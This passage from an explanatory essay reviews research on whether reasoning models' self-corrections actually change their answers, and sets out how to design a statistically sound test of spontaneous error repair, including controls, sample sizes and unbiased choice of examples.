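A researcher who altered only the check would find differences of 0.02 and 0.01 and might dismiss both. The second comparison shows that the first check can partly compensate for a damaged solution.

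### Few steps had a large effect

Zhao and colleagues first tested three open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, steps scored about 0.03 on average, with only 6.4% above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a real effect "true thinking" and steps with almost none "decorative". The two kinds were mixed throughout the reasoning.

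The 2.3% figure probably understates how much the reasoning affects the answer. To score above 0.7, a step must make a difference of more than 0.4 in both comparisons. A check that fixes every damaged solution but is never needed otherwise would score only 0.5.

Timing also lowers the scores. The method tests the model's answer immediately after each step, and early in a hard problem the model may have almost no chance of getting it right. Altering an early step then changes little, even if everything afterwards depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation. So a low score early in a transcript doesn't show that the step was unnecessary.

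### Checks that the model ignored

The timing problem matters less for self-verification, which often comes after the model has reached an answer. About 12% of self-verification steps by the 7-billion-parameter model scored below 0.005, compared with 21% for Nemotron-1.5B, a small model from Nvidia. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues found that steps scoring below 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero, so the share of checks with little effect on the answer may be higher.

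In one example, the corners of a square with 10-inch sides are cut off to make a regular octagon. The model correctly calculated the octagon's side as 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait", followed by a statement that it would compute this more accurately. It used more decimal places for √2 and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

A later version of the paper covers eleven models, including Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Altering the numbers in one verification step by the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in 100 billion.

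These results don't show what share of genuine repairs are decorative. Kang and colleagues found that most self-verification merely confirms an answer, and a check that agrees with a correct solution has little to change. The stronger evidence comes from damaging the earlier steps while leaving the check intact. When the check was low-scoring, the model gave a wrong answer, even though the check often contained enough information to reach the right one.

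### Making the model use its own check

Zhao and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between the steps a model uses and those it doesn't use. They subtracted the model's average internal activity at steps scoring zero from its average at steps scoring at least 0.9. Adding this difference to a model's activity while it processes a step is a form of steering.

One test used cases where the models had ignored an altered step and still given the right answer. If steering makes a model use that step, the answer should become wrong. The answer became wrong in 55.0% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AMC problems, compared with 4.0% for a random pattern of the same size. For the Llama model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%.

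Steering in the opposite direction was meant to make a model ignore a harmful step. The evidence for this is weaker, because random patterns often worked too. On AIME, the method restored Nemotron's right answer in 91.2% of cases, but a random pattern did so in 76.5%.

The researchers then steered the models during checks that had not been affecting their answers. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest possible average of four distinct positive even integers, which is 5. With the earlier numbers altered, the model wrote a correct check but still answered 6. Steering it during the check changed its answer to 5. In such tests, steering at the most effective layer of the network restored the right answer about half the time.

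Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly observe whether a model "truly" used a step, so they offer steering as an indirect test of their score. The score is therefore an estimate and can be wrong, for example when a model detects the wrong number in an altered step and overrides it. The answer would stay the same, and the model would appear to have ignored the step.

### Corrections that nobody announces

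*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* finds that models override wrong numbers quite often. Reasoning models first write a reasoning passage and then a separate final answer. For each question in GSM8K and a set of 500 MATH problems, GPT-5 wrote a short opening to the reasoning that ended in an arithmetic mistake. Four models continued from there, and a small checking model judged the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer separately.

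On GSM8K, the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts often reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B. On the MATH problems, the same three models gave the right answer after wrong reasoning in 41% to 59% of cases.

The paper calls this hidden self-correction. The researchers changed the setup in several ways to test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning. The table gives the share of GSM8K questions that the models answered correctly despite the uncorrected error.

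| Model | Main test | Reasoning stopped right after the error | Question hidden for the final answer | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 80.5% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-based, 8B | 55.1% | 67.3% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-based, 14B | 77.4% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-based, 32B | 74.0% | 80.1% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

Hiding the question lowered the rates but didn't eliminate the effect, so the models were not just solving the question again. The effect also persisted on new, unpublished problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

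A simpler explanation is that the model redoes each sum as it writes up its answer, which could produce the right result without it ever detecting a mistake. The final answer includes its own working, and in the duck example the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 there. It could have redone this sum even when the question was hidden, because the numbers 3 and 4 were still in the reasoning. The correction is also less hidden than the name suggests, since a reader who compares the two passages can see that 6 became 7.

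The models' internal activity gives some support to the idea that they detect the error. A simple classifier could distinguish almost perfectly between activity when the models wrote a right answer after faulty reasoning and activity when they wrote one after correct reasoning. That alone proves little, because the reasoning contradicted the answer only in the first case. But when the researchers turned the average difference in activity into a steering pattern, the words most closely associated with it included "Nope", "Wait" and "However".

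Adding the pattern raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K questions with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding mistakes in written solutions on ProcessBench, a test with human-labelled errors. This suggests that the pattern is related to noticing errors, though it could also make a model more likely to repeat calculations.

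Hidden correction was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K questions. It still gave the right final answer on about one in nine of these, or 1.9% of all questions. The other three models did so on 5% to 9% of the questions where their reasoning went wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model also gave a wrong answer after correct reasoning on 0.7% of questions.

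Self-Correction Bench found a similar gap. Redoing the sum easily fixes an error like 3 + 4 = 6, but redoing the work from the same misunderstanding of the question reproduces the error.

### What another attempt reveals

A failed transcript also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Two wrong answers may look similar even though the model would solve one problem on its next try and fail the other a hundred times in a row.

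Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, examined 1,423 cases in which small models (under 7 billion parameters) had failed a problem in mathematics, science or code at least once in ten attempts. They let the models try again and also tested interventions such as raising the temperature at one point or mixing in predictions from the pretrained model each was built from.

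Trying again was enough in 43% of cases. In another 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and some intervention worked better. Neither retrying nor any tested intervention worked in the remaining 20%. A transcript in which a model fails to fix its mistake could come from any of these groups.

The researchers sorted the failures by token probabilities, without considering what the words meant. Retrying solved 65.1% of the problems in one group and 39.6% in another, but the measurements could not reliably identify the best intervention for an individual problem.

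Islah and colleagues also used the measurements to choose an intervention automatically. In the 37% of cases where retrying did poorly and an intervention could help, this raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. But they had selected those cases partly because an intervention beat retrying, which favours any rule that always intervenes. Across all 1,423 cases, the rule did no better than retrying.

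The main experiments don't directly test the claim in the paper's full title, "(But Not by Reading Them)", because no person or language model reads the failed transcripts to predict which problems are fixable. They do show that repeated attempts and token probabilities contain information that a printed excerpt normally omits.

### When the printed reasoning is a summary

Outsiders can't read the original reasoning of several commercial models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted correction markers in the reasoning of six vision-language models that had to follow a spiral line and list its eight coloured dots in order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the counts for those three models come from the summaries.

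On the most tightly wound spirals, GPT-5.4 averaged 3,443 reasoning tokens and 1.45 correction markers per question. Kimi K3, whose full reasoning was available, averaged 4,631 tokens and 16.48 markers. Kimi K3 used about eight times as many markers per token, but GPT-5.4's summaries may have omitted most of its markers.

Hong and colleagues also used different lists of markers for different models. For Gemini, they counted bold headings containing words such as "revisit" or "mistake", while for Kimi K3 they counted "hmm" and "need check" as well as "wait". Comparisons within one model are safer because the list stays the same. All six models used more markers as the spirals became tighter, but Kimi K3's increase came entirely from longer reasoning, and its rate per token fell slightly.

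The counts are also a poor guide to which models benefited from reasoning. GPT-5.4 had the fewest markers at every level of difficulty, yet reasoning raised its accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, the largest gain of any model. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 24.23 markers on those spirals and improved little.

When a model provides only summaries of its reasoning, a published excerpt may not be the text the model generated while solving the problem. A summary can leave out a correction or compress several failed attempts into one revision. Without the original reasoning, outsiders also can't change a step and measure the effect on the answer.

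## What would a convincing test of spontaneous correction contain?

Suppose a team trains DeepSeekMath on corrections, as Yan and colleagues did, and wants to show that this makes the model correct its own errors more often. The team has to count errors and repairs with and without the training, rule out other causes of any difference, and check that the repairs changed the answers. Kang and colleagues come closest to doing all this, although they looked only at what happens after the first answer.

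### Fixing the claim in advance

Saying that a model corrects itself "more often" is ambiguous. A model that makes twice as many errors and repairs the same share of them makes twice as many repairs, but it is no better at correcting itself. The team should therefore test whether training raises the share of errors the model repairs. A model that apologised after every step would probably repair a larger share too, so the team should also predict that the model will repair more errors than it introduces by changing right answers to wrong ones.

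The plan then has to define what counts.

| Event | What the transcript must contain |
|---|---|
| Error | A step that is wrong, given the question and the steps before it |
| Repair | The model replaces the wrong step with a right one and uses it from then on |
| Failed correction | The model announces a mistake after a wrong step, but the solution stays wrong |
| False alarm | The model announces a mistake where there was none |
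| Damage | The model changes a right step or answer to a wrong one |

Under these definitions, the puppy answer contains a repair despite its faulty explanation. The footballer transcript contains damage, because the model reached 330 and then went back to 165. DeepSeek's "aha moment" doesn't fit any row, because the excerpt has no wrong step. The team should also record whether each repair came before or after the first answer, since a count of changed answers would miss the puppy repair.

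Preregistration means writing such a plan before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as best practice. The network also advises evaluators to divide the problems into three sets: two to five problems to read by hand, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test. These shares are only a starting point, and here they would leave too few errors to count, because 20% of the GSM8K test set is 264 problems. A team that needs little tuning can keep most of the problems for the final test.

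The network's guidance covers tests of what models can do but excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way. A repair rate partly measures both, so the team has to settle some questions itself. The most important is how to word the prompt, which must not ask the model to check its work. According to the checklist by Kamoi and colleagues, the prompt for the first answer should also be as strong as possible.

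The team should sample several answers to each problem at a temperature chosen in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to make results less noisy. In this test, a different temperature could also change how often the model makes errors and corrects them.

### Giving both models the same errors

A model's repair rate depends on which errors it makes as well as how good it is at repairing them. Suppose a model makes 100 easy errors and repairs 40 of them, and makes 100 hard errors and repairs 10. Its repair rate is 25%. Training then teaches it to avoid 80 of the easy errors and changes nothing else. It now repairs 8 of the 20 remaining easy errors and 10 of the 100 hard ones, so its overall repair rate falls to 15%, although its rate for each kind of error is unchanged.

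To avoid this problem, the team can cut transcripts from both models right after the first wrong step and have both models continue each one several times. Both models then face the same wrong steps, half of them their own. These planted errors are also realistic, unlike 9 × 4 = 15. The team should do the same with transcripts cut after a right step, to compare how often the models raise false alarms.

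The team should report results separately for each model's openings, because QwQ recovered far more often from its own altered openings than from another model's. The team also needs the counts from ordinary answers, which show how often repairs happen in normal use. If the repair rate rises on the shared errors but falls in ordinary answers, the training has probably both improved the model's repairs and removed the errors that were easiest to repair.

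### Labelling thousands of transcripts

No team will read every transcript closely, so the test needs automatic labels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends running several detection methods in parallel and reading the cases where they disagree. For self-correction, one method could search for markers such as "wait" and "actually", and another could use an LLM judge. In the paper's example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some clear refusals to do a cybersecurity task, because the models refused in many different ways.

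LLM judges miss errors too. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested several judges on 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had labelled the incorrect steps. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the incorrect steps, and 18.3% of the steps it flagged were correct.

Errors that the judge misses can inflate the measured repair rate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors and repairs 150, a rate of 15%. A judge that finds 625 of the errors will probably find most of the repaired ones, because the model has pointed them out. If all 150 are among the 625, the measured rate is 24%. A model that announces its repairs more clearly could therefore seem to repair more.

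Combining judges can help. Wang and colleagues pooled the verdicts of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and got better results than Opus 4.6 at 8% to 16% of the cost. Using a better single judge also helps. GPT-5.4 alone did much better than Opus 4.6.

People then have to check a sample of the labels. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from every category, including transcripts in which the detector found nothing, and hiding the detector's label and the expected result from the checkers. Blinding is harder here because the S3C-Math models always apologise in the same words, so a checker could recognise which model wrote the answer. The team could replace every correction marker with the same neutral symbol before the checkers read the transcripts.

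The answer key also needs checking. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults, including ambiguous instructions and grading errors, in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test where models act as airline customer-service agents. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that models completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Even a few faults would matter in a test of repairs. If a model gets 94% of 500 problems right according to the answer key, it has 30 apparent errors. If the key is wrong on 1% of the problems, up to five of those errors could be right answers.

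### Four comparisons

Each comparison addresses a different rival explanation.

| Compare the trained model's answers with | Rival explanation | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model before training | It already corrected itself this often | The repair rates are similar |
| Answers from a model trained on the same problems and number of tokens, without corrections | Any extra training on these problems would have helped | This model's repair rate rises as much |
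| Fresh attempts that use the same number of generated tokens | Longer answers just give the model more chances | Fresh attempts give as many right answers |
| The same transcripts with the correction removed or cut short | The correction is decorative | The model is right as often without it |

The first comparison is the easiest, and it matters because Liu and colleagues found that a base model already corrected itself on a question that another project had used to show the effect of training.

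For the second, the team has to decide what to replace the corrections with. Yan and colleagues repeated existing solutions, which added no new text. A fairer substitute would be a second correct solution to the same problem, worded differently and about as long as the correction it replaces.

Matching training sets by token count can leave them with different problems. Kang and colleagues used an equal token budget, so their training sets had different numbers of problems. Their experiment on corrective transcripts used the same problems in every set, which is the better design for this claim.

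#### Fresh attempts

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to do the third comparison. The study tested seven ways of prompting models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including several in which the model reviewed its own work. Mirzaei sampled 16 ordinary answers to each problem, repeatedly drew smaller groups from them, and took the most common answer in each group. Mirzaei then plotted the accuracy of these answers against the number of tokens generated, and compared each method with the curve at the same number of tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably more accurate than fresh attempts. In ten of them, the method was reliably less accurate, and all ten involved the model inspecting its own output.

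*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports similar results for small models that write code. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflecting on a failed program did 6.1 percentage points worse than starting again. The two methods did equally well in a 7-billion-parameter model, but reflecting used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Both studies tested prompted correction, so their results may not apply to spontaneous correction, but the method does. Suppose the model trained on corrections uses 400 tokens per answer and the comparison model uses 300. A fair test could compare a vote over six answers from the trained model with a vote over eight from the comparison model, since each vote uses 2,400 tokens. If the comparison model's vote is more accurate, the corrections may still be genuine, but they are a poor use of the tokens.

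Mirzaei also found a good reason to count corrections as well as right answers. The Reflexion method prompts the model to check its answer and retries only if the model labels it incorrect. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct, so it never retried. The method still scored well for the compute it used, because it amounted to a single ordinary attempt. From the score alone, a reader could have credited the result to reflection that never took place.

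#### Removing the correction

For the fourth comparison, the team could make three versions of each transcript that contains a correction. The first keeps everything up to and including the corrected step. The second removes the apology and explanation but keeps the corrected step. The third stops just before the apology, and the software prevents the model from writing a correction marker. The model continues each version several times.

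If the first version leads to the right answer more often than the third, the correction passage helped. If the first and second do equally well, the explanation added little once the new step was there, as seems to have happened in the puppy transcript. Blocking markers may make the model write unnaturally, so the team should also block equally common but unrelated words and see whether accuracy falls.

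The result depends on where the team cuts the transcript. Kang and colleagues estimated in two ways how much Qwen3-8B gained after its first answer, and the estimates were close on average but differed on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, labelling full transcripts gave a gain of 0.4 points, while stopping the model when a detector found its first answer lowered its score by 4.2 points. On Math500, the gain was 5.2 points and the drop was 3.0. The detector may have stopped some AIME solutions at an intermediate result, before the model had given an answer.

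The team should also run the whole procedure on two batches of answers from the same model. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

### How many errors are enough?

To estimate a repair rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

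errors. For a rate of 15% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.0009, or about 545 errors. If one first answer in five is wrong, the team needs about 2,700 transcripts to get them.

This assumes that the errors are independent, but answers to the same problem often fail in the same way. If each problem with any errors has m of them, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many errors. With four errors per problem and a correlation of 0.3, it needs 1.9 times as many.

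Comparing two models requires a larger sample of errors than measuring one. The table also gives the number of errors needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 10% to 15%. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this kind of calculation.

| Aim | Errors needed | Transcripts, if 20% of first answers are wrong | Transcripts, if 6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a 15% rate to within 3 points, independent errors | 545 | 2,700 | 9,100 |
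| The same, correlated errors | 1,030 | 5,200 | 17,200 |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 15%, independent errors | 680 per model | 3,400 per model | 11,400 per model |
| The same, correlated errors | 1,300 per model | 6,500 per model | 21,600 per model |

Testing an accurate model takes far more transcripts, so the team should choose problems that its model often gets wrong. It should also add more problems rather than sample more answers to each one. In *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of new statistical guidance, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Sampling more answers can measure the first almost exactly, but the number of questions limits the precision of the second, however many times the model answers each one.

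To get an accurate margin of error, the team can use a bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws problems at random from the test, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each problem together, and recalculates the repair rate each time. The spread of the results gives the margin. According to work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

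The team should name one main result in advance. If it runs 20 independent tests and none of the differences is real, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the usual 5% level. When Mirzaei corrected for all 36 comparisons, the number of reliably worse results fell from ten to two.

### Five repairs out of 30

A large difference in repair rates can rest on very few errors. In January 2026, Li reported an "Accuracy-Correction Paradox", in which the strongest of three models was the worst at repairing its errors when asked to review them. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% of 500 problems right and repaired 16.7% of its 30 errors. GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and repaired 26.8% of its errors.

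DeepSeek's 16.7% is 5 errors out of 30, and GPT-3.5's 26.8% is 45 out of 168. Li's 95% confidence intervals are 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5, so DeepSeek's interval contains all of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's rate is 10 points higher, but the interval for the difference runs from about 25 points in GPT-3.5's favour to 5 points in DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors without a hint, and three more repairs would have raised its rate to 26.7% and removed the paradox. It repaired 8 when Li's prompt included the model's own guess about where the error was, although the paper says that such hints hurt all three models. With only 30 errors, neither the paradox nor the effect of the hint is reliable for this model.

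Li suggests the paradox arises because strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. The paper classifies 44% of DeepSeek's errors as misreadings of the problem, 33% as faulty logic and 22% as miscalculations. These percentages can't cover all 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%. They would fit four, three and two errors out of nine. Li acknowledges as a limitation that the models classified their own errors.

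Another part of the study, which allowed up to three rounds of review, provides better evidence for Li's explanation. GPT-3.5 corrected 114 of its 168 errors and DeepSeek corrected 6 of its 30, a gap far too large to be chance. However, the test included only wrong answers, so extra rounds of guessing could add corrections without turning any right answers wrong. The two models also made their errors on different problems, and DeepSeek's were probably harder.

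Li mentions the small number of DeepSeek errors as a limitation and suggests using harder problems or planted errors. The study would have needed about 260 errors from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. At DeepSeek's error rate, that means about 4,300 answers. Having each model review the other's wrong solutions would more directly test the explanation that DeepSeek's errors are deeper. If they are, GPT-3.5 should struggle with them too.

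### Choosing the examples to print

Dubois and colleagues recommend using examples only to communicate a result and basing conclusions on the full set of transcripts. Researchers can still choose examples that give readers an accurate picture. Suppose the test produced these invented results from 2,725 answers.

| What happened | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error, then a repair | 82 | 15% of answers with an error |
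| Error, then a failed correction | 120 | 22% of answers with an error |
| Error, with no attempt to correct it | 343 | 63% of answers with an error |
| No error, then a harmless false alarm | 44 | 2.0% of the other answers |
| No error, then a false alarm that spoils the answer | 11 | 0.5% of the other answers |
| No error and no false alarm | 2,125 | 97.5% of the other answers |

Assuming the model announced every repair, it announced a mistake in 257 answers and repaired the mistake in only 82 (32%). A paper that prints a single successful repair leaves out the 175 answers in which the model announced a mistake but didn't repair it. It would be better to print one or two answers from each of the first five rows, with the row's rate beside each. Each example should include the full question, prompt and answer, since a shortened version can leave out the mistake that the model is supposed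 to have corrected.

A computer should draw the examples at random, and both the plan and the paper should state the seed, the number that determines which examples the computer picks. If the plan doesn't fix the seed, an author could keep trying new ones until the examples look impressive. If 20% of repairs look impressive, two random repairs will both look impressive only 4% of the time, but an author who tries 50 seeds has an 87% chance of getting at least one such pair.

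The team should also release every transcript, with its labels. Kirgis and colleagues argue that releasing transcripts should be the default for major benchmarks and model releases, with restricted access where privacy, trade secrets or leaked test questions are a concern. Those concerns hardly apply to a paper using public maths problems. At 300 tokens each, 5,200 answers would take up only about six megabytes.

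### What a short paper can manage

A short paper on a training method can't include all of this, because it usually has a page or two for analysis and each extra comparison model requires another training run. In its guidance, the network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to set priorities, but it doesn't say which steps should come first.

Much of the test takes little computation. Mirzaei generated answers on a single machine without a graphics processor. With short answers, 5,200 transcripts come to about 1.6 million tokens. Reasoning models take far more computation to test. Qwen3-8B averaged about 15,000 tokens per answer in Kang and colleagues' study, and at that length the same number of transcripts would come to nearly 79 million tokens.

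Authors can also add better controls without more training runs by using fewer base models. Yan and colleagues trained several versions of each of six base models. Using three base models, with a better control for each, would have given stronger evidence about what caused the improvement, but weaker evidence about how widely the method works.

To the objection that reading transcripts costs too much, Kirgis and colleagues reply that a close reading of a few often tells researchers more than extra test runs would. A minimum version for a short paper could use the answers that the authors have already generated for their score table:

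1. Define a repair and a false alarm before reading the answers.
2. Count announced corrections in the models with and without the new training, on the same problems.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which model wrote them check 100 random answers, half with a correction marker and half without.
4. Report repairs, failed corrections, false alarms and damage as counts, with their denominators.
5. Print three random answers that contain a correction, and release the rest.

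At three minutes per answer, the check in step 3 would take five hours.

This version can show roughly how often the trained model corrects itself and whether it does so more than the comparison model. It can't show that the corrections improved the answers, or that the correction examples, rather than another part of the training, caused any difference between the models. Authors who can't run the other comparisons can leave those two claims out.
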